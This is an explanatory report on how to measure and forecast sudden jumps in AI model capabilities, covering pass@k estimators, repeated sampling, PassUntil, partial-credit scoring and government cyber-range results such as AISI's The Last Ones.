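Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict from the loss on the correct answer, mostly because accuracy also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% on a four-option question. If it splits the other 60% evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same. These differences don't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends on which option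 has the highest probability on each question, not on the average probability.

The Brier score doesn't help much here, since it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. The earlier advice to look for smooth progress in a continuous score is therefore harder to apply to multiple-choice exams than to arithmetic, where counting correct digits can reveal a trend hidden by the zero scores. To forecast exam performance, a forecaster would have to predict how the model's probability on each wrong answer will change, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues leave open whether anyone can do that reliably.

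### The luck of a training run

Most plots in this debate show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

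At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, models that could mostly do the longer sums and models that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. In a similar counting task, they could pick one seed whose scores jumped at a certain size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

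There was also a real minimum size. One-layer models never managed the longer sums, and successful runs first appeared at three layers. Most runs didn't succeed until the models were much larger, so a plot with one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

Their test on a real language model is closer to actual benchmarks. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, reset the last layers of each to different random values, and retrained them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, some copies scored near 0% and the others 25% or more. The copies near 0% had not learned to answer in the required format, so their zeros were partly structural. A model with three times as many parameters learned the format every time.

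We don't know how far this carries over to the largest models, because training one 80 times would be too expensive. If it does carry over, some jumps between releases are partly luck, and a new model's chance of acquiring a skill may be rising steadily even when published scores jump suddenly.

### Bringing the jump forward with finetuning

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to predict a jump while every available model still scores at chance. Their method uses finetuning, which means further training on examples of one task. They found that finetuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, so a weaker model can show the improvement. With more finetuning data, models begin to beat chance at an even higher loss.

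They describe a test score by a flat line that bends upward:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the chance level, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is the slope after that point. The weak models are finetuned on different amounts of data D, and the shift in E is fitted as E = k × (log D)^α + C. Extending this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt predicts the loss at which models will start to improve without finetuning.

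The researchers fitted the curve to partly trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, an open model, and checked the predictions against the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. To see how much warning the method could give, they removed the stronger of the small models. The predictions still held using only models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to improve on MMLU, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the factor was only about 2. If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, the better results would give about a year's warning.

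The most relevant case for hard benchmarks is APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of them, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. Using finetuned versions of these models, Snell and colleagues estimated that scores would begin to rise at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because there was no larger LLaMA 2 model.

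The method requires access to the model itself, preferably with saved copies from different stages of training, and enough example tasks. This rules out most commercial models and many of the hardest benchmarks, which have only a few dozen problems. The method also doesn't explain why the jumps happen. Snell and colleagues don't know whether finetuning speeds up a real change inside the model or brings out an ability already there.

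### Long chains in practice

The 20-step table assumed that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions and turn the formula around. A model with reliability p per step can complete, with probability s, a task of length

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

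At s = 50%, this gives 69 steps for a reliability of 0.99 and 693 steps for 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a single step makes the feasible task ten times longer. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on a test of short questions while it continues at full speed, or even accelerates, on long tasks. (The constant-hazard model of task length makes the same assumption about time instead of steps.)

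An experiment then tested how well the assumptions hold. Each model received a list that paired common words with whole numbers, and had to keep a running total as new words came in. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect run after 15 turns.

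Part of the reason is that reliability fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to find out why. Even with a perfect record, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself was a problem. With mistakes in the record, models made more mistakes. Larger models coped better with length but not with their own past errors. Models trained to reason at length before answering were not affected by those errors. The effect of past errors matters for partial credit and for tasks where a model can recover, but not for a score that requires a perfect run, because the run fails at the first error.

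Studies of AI agents disagree about the other assumptions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and infers that errors are positively correlated. But positive correlation alone should make reliability fall more slowly. If a model gets 90% of steps right and its errors are independent, it completes 12% of 20-step tasks. If all its errors fall in the same tenth of the runs, it completes the other 90%. A faster decline more likely means that errors become more common in longer tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes instead that agents make mistakes no more often on long tasks but rarely catch an early one. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey, calls independent errors a useful null model, not an established law.

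The table is therefore only a rough guide to how sharp a jump will be. Scores rise more gently if errors cluster in a few runs, but they can jump just because a model starts checking its work. If a model that gets 90% of steps right learns to catch and fix half its errors, it ends up with 95% of steps right, and its success rate on 20-step tasks triples from 12% to 36%.

### Jumps between release dates

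Wei and colleagues mostly compared models of the same family, which differ in size and compute but share most of their design. A sudden rise in a plot of scores against release dates could come from changes in size, training data, training methods, tools or the time allowed for each answer.

In the original paper, Wei and colleagues reported that LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, while a PaLM model with 62 billion scored above chance with less compute. They suggested better training data and architectural differences as possible reasons.

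Reasoning models give a much larger example. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps of the running total a model could do in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, a version of the same model with the same number of parameters but trained to reason before it answers, managed over 100. If the steps were independent, V3 would have solved at most about 4% of 100-step problems, and R1 at least 80%. The training doesn't explain the whole gap, because R1 could also write out intermediate results, which helps models without this training too.

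Such a change can break a trend in a way that growth in size usually doesn't. A trend line fitted to the step reliability of several older models may correctly predict the reliability of larger models built by the same recipe, yet fail to predict that of the first reasoning model. Gaps between releases can also make scores jump. If one release has a step reliability of 0.80 and the next has 0.95, the plot shows a score of 1% followed by 36%, even if partly trained versions of the new model would have filled in every score between.

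### How to tell an artefact from a real change

Researchers can test the scoring explanation's numerical predictions on old models. If a model scored 0 on 50 tasks of 20 steps each, they can give it single steps, each starting from a correct intermediate result. If it gets 80% of them right, it should solve about 1.2% of whole tasks. Researchers can then look for those rare successes by sampling repeatedly, as in the PassUntil method. About 12 successes would be expected in 1,000 independent attempts, so finding none would be strong evidence against the explanation.

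Testing the old model on shorter versions of the task is another way to check whether scoring caused the jump. If it did, the model should do fairly well on two or three steps, and its success rate should fall geometrically as the task gets longer. If the model scores zero even on a one-step version, small errors multiplying across steps can't explain the zero.

However, the average score over all steps can mislead. Suppose an old model gets each of 19 steps in a 20-step task right 99% of the time but can never do the remaining one. It averages 18.8 steps out of 20 and solves no tasks. A newer model that can also do the remaining step equally reliably averages 19.8 steps and solves 82% of tasks. On a plot of partial credit, this looks like a small, smooth improvement, although the newer model has gained an ability the old one lacked. Researchers therefore need to look at each kind of step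 separately.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends a similar breakdown of benchmarks into easy and hard subsets. It considers a claim of emergence stronger if the jump also persists under a different scoring method and a different prompt, and if researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it. Changing the prompt would catch cases like the Qwen copies that failed because of the answer format. Finding a mechanism is the hardest check, and it could also be the most useful for predicting future jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, argues that trends from smaller models are of limited use for predicting when a larger one will acquire a dangerous ability, unless researchers understand how such transitions happen.

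All these tests need access to the old models or at least to their full answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could rescore GPT-3 because OpenAI still offered it to the public, but they couldn't rescore PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, whose developers had kept them private.

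## Sampling many attempts to measure very low success rates

A model with a success rate of 0.04% will almost certainly score zero on a single run of a 50-task test, but it should succeed about eight times in 20,000 attempts. Running it 400 times on each task therefore lets the analyst estimate its success rate instead of inventing a value. If a newer model solves 5 of the 50 tasks a year later, the success rate has grown 250-fold, which means it doubled about every 1.5 months.

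All eight successes might come from one task, though, so the estimate is more reliable for these 50 tasks than for others of the same kind.

### Estimating pass@k

Researchers usually summarise repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on a set of 164 short programming problems called HumanEval. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. On one of the harder problems, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, but 100 attempts had a 39% chance of producing at least one correct program.

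Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a pass@k that is too low on average, because the formula is a curve and errors in p don't cancel out. Chen and colleagues use an unbiased estimator instead. If c of n attempts succeeded, it is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success. Suppose 1 of 10 attempts succeeded and k is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 126 of them miss the success, so the estimate is 50%. The simple formula gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The unbiased estimator needs at least k attempts per task, and it still returns zero if every attempt failed.

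The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, also affects the result. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A success rate measured at a high temperature may therefore differ from a published one.

### PassUntil

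Giving every task the same number of attempts wastes computing on easy tasks and may still be too few for hard ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed a method called PassUntil that keeps sampling until the model succeeds:

1. Sample an answer and check it immediately.
2. Repeat until r answers have passed, and record the total number of attempts, K.
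3. Estimate the success rate on that task as r/K.
4. Do this for a series of small models and fit a curve relating success rate to model size.
5. Extend the curve to a larger model.

Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts if the model had not succeeded, so the smallest rate they could detect was around 0.001%.

r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, but with such a small r it is noisy and too high on average. If the true rate is 0.1% and r is 1, the first success will come somewhere between attempt 50 and attempt 3,000 about 90% of the time, so the estimate could be anything from 2% to 0.03%. Its average is about 0.7%, seven times the true rate. With r set to 2, the average is about twice the true rate. The error with r = 1 is proportionally larger for weaker models, which makes growth look too slow. For r of 2 or more, (r−1)/(K−1) is unbiased.

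The curve again comes from multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If the loss on each token falls toward zero as a power of the number of parameters N, the success rate is

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are constants. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line, because ln(−ln(success rate)) equals ln c − α ln N.

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters has a success rate of 0.001% and one with a billion has 0.3%. Both would usually score zero on a 50-task test. The negative logarithm of the success rate falls from 11.5 to 5.8, roughly halving, so for 10 billion parameters the curve predicts 2.9, or a success rate of 5.3%. Someone who assumed the rate would grow 300-fold again would predict 90%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed curve as well as on the measured rates.

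Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data and used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. They first fitted a curve to the average over all problems, then fitted each problem separately, using the loss on a known correct answer to help with problems that the small models rarely solved. The tests were HumanEval, questions about dates, and guessing films from emoji.

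| Test (model series) | Actual rate | Predicted from the average | Predicted problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (2) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date questions (2) | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji films (2) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the problem-by-problem prediction was off by 0.05% of the actual value. In the last row it was off by 19%, which is still good for a rate that an ordinary test would probably record as zero. But the extrapolation was short, because the target model was only 1.6 times larger than the largest model used for the fit.

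The curve also failed on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, where success rates grew faster than the formula allows. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit. Hu and colleagues proved that multi-step reasoning can't explain the faster growth if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step eventually limits the success rate of the whole task. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the data better, but they describe their check of this hypothesis as superficial. If they are right, a trend measured while the weaker mechanism dominates will underestimate later progress.

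### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

OpenAI had used a similar curve a few months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval results, registered before training finished and based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast used the mean log pass rate, the average over problems of the logarithm of the success rate:

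−mean(ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants (this k is not the number of attempts).

Averaging logarithms gives hard problems much more weight. If a model solves three problems 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time, its average success rate is 36%, but its mean log pass rate is −2.4, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 9%. If the rate on the hardest problem were 0.05%, the average success rate would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 4%. The mean log pass rate can therefore show progress on problems that contribute almost nothing to the average success rate.

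The log pass rate is undefined for a problem that a model never solves, so OpenAI restricted the relationship to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of samples. It also set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

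This was an impressive forecast over three orders of magnitude of compute, but it covered only problems on which the small models already had measurable success. OpenAI hypothesised that the relationship holds for every HumanEval problem, but the forecast couldn't test this. Restricting the fit in the same way on a benchmark designed to defeat existing models might leave very few problems to use.

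Later tests with open models produced reliable forecasts over a shorter range. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used partly and fully trained versions of Pythia, a family of small open models, to predict how the one trained with the most compute would do on school mathematics problems. Forecasts from compute were reliable only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, or about one and a half for pass@10,000.

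### How success grows with the number of attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured the share of problems a model solved at least once. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small model Gemma-2B solved 7.1% with 10,000 attempts per problem. Its success rate with one attempt (pass@1) was 0.02%, which would look like zero on a plot.

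For most models and tasks, pass@k followed the formula exp(a × k^b) fairly closely, with a and b fitted to the data. Brown and colleagues plotted the curves with attempts on a logarithmic axis. Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, but those of weaker models lay further to the right. The distance between two curves could measure progress. If an old model needs 1,000 attempts to solve as many problems as a new one solves with 10, the new model is 100 times more efficient in attempts, even if the old one scores zero on an ordinary test.

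The smooth aggregate curve is odd, because pass@k on any single problem approaches 100% exponentially fast. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by differences in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of problems with success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%:

| Attempts per problem | pass@k, mixed difficulty | pass@k, all problems at the average rate |
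|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 25% |
| 100 | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 68% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 91% | nearly 100% |

When problems vary in difficulty, each tenfold increase in attempts mostly solves one more group of problems, so pass@k rises steadily. If every problem instead had the average success rate of 2.8%, a few hundred attempts would solve almost everything. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved that −ln(pass@k) falls as k^(−b) for large k when the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so we can use the shape of the curve to infer how many of a benchmark's problems are very hard for that model.

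A model's average success rate is therefore a poor guide to its pass@k. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) gives an example with answers limited to 512 tokens. A forecast of repeated success based on uncorrected predicted success rates was 90.1%, but the actual figure was 51.4%. After correcting those rates and allowing for unexplained differences between questions, the forecast was 52.1%.

The correction used a beta-binomial model, which treats the success rates of different problems as draws from a beta distribution, a curve that can take many shapes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use the same model to predict pass@k for more attempts than they can run. They criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes, because the points all come from the same samples and the slope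 may still change at larger k. They also recommend giving the hardest problems the most attempts, because easy problems contribute almost nothing to the estimate at large k.

However, a beta distribution assumes that every problem has a success rate above zero, so it always predicts that pass@k will eventually reach 100%, even if the model cannot solve some of the problems.

Researchers also use repeated sampling to compare current models. *Blind Spots* (2026) ran each model 32 times on command-line tasks. On one set of tasks, the small model Tmax-9B reached 84.0% with 32 attempts, while the much stronger GLM-5.2 reached 72.8% with one. GLM-5.2 led by 17.7 points when both models had one attempt and by 8 points when both had 32.

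A model with a high pass@k can still be unreliable. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a study of 507 business tasks, Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 was only 17.60%. For GPT-6 Astra, that chance was 46.89%. Comparing an old model's pass@20 with a new model's pass@1 understates progress, because the old model gets 20 chances to succeed and the new model gets one.

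### Expert best-of-N

Some tasks are so long that thousands of unaided attempts may all fail. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) proposed expert best-of-N, in which a human expert steers the model. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) describes and tests this method. At each step, the model generates N possible continuations, and the researchers sort them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert goes down the list and picks the first one that looks likely to make progress.

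The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model has received. Choosing option i counts as log₂(i(i+1)) bits of help, and the estimated chance of success without help is 2 to the power of minus the total bits. Suppose a task takes three steps and the expert picks options 1, 3 and 2. These choices count as log₂ 2, log₂ 12 and log₂ 6 bits, or 1, 3.58 and 2.58, for a total of 7.17. The estimated success rate is therefore 1 in 144, or 0.7%. Measuring this rate directly would take 144 attempts on average just to get one success.

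Højmark and colleagues found that this number is usually far too low, even though one might expect it to be an upper limit on what the model could do alone, since the expert can only help. They used the method on ten tasks easy enough to measure the success rate directly with 100 attempts. On one task, the model succeeded in 79% of attempts, but the method's estimate was 0.4%. On another, a trivial exercise in repeatedly doubling a number, GPT-3.5 succeeded 96% of the time, and the estimate was again 0.4%.

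The error comes from charging at least one bit per step. Even if every continuation is good and the expert always takes the first, the estimate halves at each step, so eight trivial steps reduce it to 1 in 256. Højmark and colleagues argue that no conversion from bits to probabilities can repair this, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can give it the same number of bits as a hard one. An analyst who used the method for an old model and ordinary scores for a new one would probably find growth that is much too fast. The method is better suited to showing that a model can produce the necessary steps at all. (Dividing a task into milestones is another way to avoid waiting for a complete success.)

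### Extrapolating to rare events

Some researchers forecast rare successes from the upper end of a distribution of low probabilities. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether a model that behaves well on a few hundred test prompts would misbehave on any of many thousands. For each prompt, they estimated the probability of misbehaviour, which was often tiny but above zero.

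They then looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the negative logarithm of the highest probability should fall by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. If this value is 20 for the worst prompt in 100 and 14 for the worst in 1,000, the factor is 0.7. The worst prompt in 100,000 should then have a value of about 6.9, which is a probability of about 0.1%, compared with about two in a billion for the worst prompt in 100.

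Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest probabilities in test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. With only ten points, a forecast can depend heavily on which prompts were in the test set.

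In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided drawing billions of samples by calculating the probability of a particular output directly from the model's token probabilities. This method doesn't transfer easily to benchmarks. A programming problem has many correct solutions, so the probability of one of them is only a lower limit on the success rate. Importance sampling also reduces the number of samples needed, by drawing them from a modified model that produces the rare outcome more often, then reweighting them to match the original model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 with only 500 samples.

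Neither study dealt with progress between model releases. In principle, Jones and colleagues' method could estimate how many tasks a weak model would have to try before it reached one it could solve, if researchers could measure its success rates on the tasks it usually fails.

### Costs, lucky answers and true zeros

A model with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, so each tenfold drop in the success rate requires ten times as many attempts. One success is not enough for a good estimate. The relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of successes, so the error is about 30% with ten successes and 10% with a hundred. At a success rate of 0.1%, ten successes take about 10,000 attempts.

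The cost of sampling many attempts depends on the task. In 2024, Brown and colleagues paid 0.72 cents per attempt to have a DeepSeek model try to fix software bugs, so 10,000 attempts at one bug would have cost $72. The same number of attempts at one FrontierMath Erdős problem would cost $3 million if each attempt used the full $300 allowed per problem.

Mistakes in checking matter more as the true success rate falls. If the true rate is p and a checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the measured rate is p + (1−p)f. Suppose f is 0.1% and the true rate rises from 0.001% to 1% in a year. The true rate rises a thousandfold, but the measured rate rises only elevenfold, so the doubling time appears to be 3.5 months instead of 1.2. About 99% of the old model's apparent successes would be false. Sampling more attempts can't fix this, because it reduces random error but not the checker's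 mistakes.

Correct answers reached by luck have the same effect. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues counted an attempt as correct if its final answer matched, so some of these successes were probably lucky guesses. For this reason, Hu and colleagues removed from their emoji test films whose titles are common words, and they restrict PassUntil to tasks on which random guessing scores zero.

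Even thousands of attempts per problem may give only an upper bound on the success rate. Brown and colleagues gave Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of CodeContests problems, and every model failed every attempt, which puts the bound for each problem at about 0.03%. They point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write every correct answer. The success rate on written answers may therefore never be exactly zero unless the zero is structural, and a rate of one in a trillion is no evidence of skill.

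## Partial credit for unfinished tasks

Repeated sampling ignores progress made in failed attempts. A model that completes 16 of 32 steps and a model that never gets started both score zero. Partial credit, a score for progress on an unfinished task, can distinguish them with far fewer attempts. This matters most for long tasks, where thousands of attempts would cost too much. But the resulting trend depends on how researchers assign the points.

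### Forms of partial credit

Some tasks have a natural continuous score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used seven such tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems meant to take a human expert about eight hours each. In one, the model has to make a training program run faster and is scored on the running time. In another, it has to repair a damaged language model and is scored on the repaired model's loss. Even a weak model can get partial credit for a small improvement, but a model that can't produce a working program gets none, however close it came.

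Sub-questions test parts of a problem separately. ZeroBench, a set of 100 visual puzzles on which every model initially scored 0%, also has 334 easier sub-questions, or about 3.3 per puzzle. The best of the 20 models in the original tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered about 24% of them. If a model had to get all of a puzzle's sub-questions right and its errors were independent, a 24% success rate on sub-questions would mean solving about 0.9% of the puzzles. Such a model would still score zero on 100 puzzles 43% of the time. Doubling the sub-question score to 48% would raise the puzzle score about tenfold, to 8.6%. The sub-questions can therefore rank models that all score zero on the puzzles, but the two scores grow at different rates. These estimated puzzle scores are probably too high, because a model also has to work out which sub-questions to ask.

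A milestone is a defined intermediate step that testers record separately. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 cybersecurity tasks, each with an ordered series of milestones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran it on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a score of 32%, ahead of 24% for the earlier GLM-5.2. The best models reached the top milestone on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 reached it on none, so its score does not mean it could finish a third of the tasks.

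With a graded rubric, a person can give partial credit to an unfinished solution. Kwa and colleagues gave three models real programming issues from METR's own code, and the code's maintainers graded the results. A solution got 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental redesign. On one issue GPT-4o averaged 0.02 over 12 attempts, so one attempt must have earned 0.25 and the other eleven 0. On three of the six issues, every attempt by every model got 0. The rubric didn't remove the floor on those issues, because it gives 0 to everything from an empty file to a serious attempt built on the wrong design.

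Rubrics also add noise because graders disagree. Different maintainers' grades correlated at 88% to 91%, but for outside contractors the correlation was only 50% to 60%. If a benchmark changes graders between model generations, part of the measured progress may come from a change in how strictly they grade.

### Step counts before the first success

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model had done so until April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

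| Model | Released | Average steps, of 32 | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models tested by July 2026 | – | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is inferred from the result for GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5.

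If only completed attempts counted, both Opus models would score zero. But the later one got about five steps further, so models were improving before any of them finished the task. Earlier models are harder to compare because AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 10 million tokens instead of 100 million, and models tend to get further with more tokens.

Most of the rise in average steps from Opus 4.6 (16) to Mythos Preview (22) came from Mythos Preview's three completed attempts. If those count as 32 steps each, its other seven attempts averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6. By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3's nine failures averaged about 15 steps. A plausible explanation is that there is a difficult stretch somewhere past the middle of the range, and that models that get through it often finish. A straight-line extrapolation of the step count from the two Opus models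 would have put the first completions later than April.

The floor effect returned on AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while both newer models solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12. Success went straight from 0% to 100%, and these counts can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed near the start or near the end.

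Continuous measures such as time and cost still separate the two models at the top of the scale. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Pass marks and continuous scores

Researchers can also turn partial credit back into pass or fail by setting a pass mark. Kwa and colleagues did this with RE-Bench, where a model passed a task if it at least matched the average score of human experts who had worked on it for seven to nine hours.

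| Model | RE-Bench | HCAST (mostly shorter tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| o3 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o never passed a task on RE-Bench, although it solved 30% of HCAST, a more varied set of software tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. The models in the middle rank differently in the two columns. This is unsurprising because RE-Bench has only seven tasks with about eight runs on each, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.07 is about two successes.

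A pass mark can make a moderate improvement look like a leap, a point also raised in the debate over emergent abilities. If a model's scores on repeated runs of a task are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it reaches a pass mark of 0.7 about 2% of the time. A successor with a mean of 0.7 passes half the time.

Continuous scores have their own bias, as METR found when it recalculated its main trend with them. That trend tracks the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model can complete it half the time. With continuous scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of nearly two hours, about the same as the stronger o3 had under the standard pass-or-fail rule.

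Kwa and colleagues think continuous scoring gets more information from the eight-hour tasks but overstates the horizons of recent models. An average score of 0.5 is usually easier to reach than matching a human expert in half of all attempts. If a model scores exactly 0.5 every time on an eight-hour task and never reaches the human standard, its pass rate is 0%, but continuous scoring treats it as half successful, as if eight hours were within its horizon.

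They also think the slope is probably too steep, because long tasks are more likely to have continuous scores. An older model's horizon falls among short tasks, which are mostly pass or fail under either rule, so the new rule changes it less. A newer model's horizon falls among long tasks, where partial credit adds more points. The new rule raises the end of the trend line more than the beginning, which makes the models seem to improve faster than they did. o3 was above the long-run trend under both rules.

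Mixing the two rules within one task set is risky when the type of score varies with task length, though neither rule is simply wrong.

### Two weightings of a ten-step task

Even when every step has a clear pass or fail, someone has to decide how much each step is worth. Suppose a task has ten steps in a fixed order and takes a human expert ten hours: 15 minutes for each of the first four steps, an hour for each of the next four, and two and a half hours for each of the last two. Three models, released a year apart, complete two, four and eight steps.

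| Model | Steps completed | Equal weights | Weighted by expert time | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Year 2 | 4 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Year 3 | 8 | 80% | 50% | 0% |

With equal weights, the score doubles every 12 months. Weighted by expert time, it doubles in the first year and grows fivefold in the second, when the doubling time is about five months. The same three runs therefore show either steady progress or a sharp acceleration, depending on the weights. Over the two years, the average doubling time is 12 months with equal weights and 7.2 months with expert-time weights.

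Counting steps is simple and needs no estimates of human time, while weighting by time stops a few trivial early steps from dominating the score. Step counts also depend on how the designers divide the task. According to The Decoder, AISI's chart of The Last Ones marks the range in both 32 steps and nine milestones, and an average over the milestones might rise at a different rate from an average over the steps.

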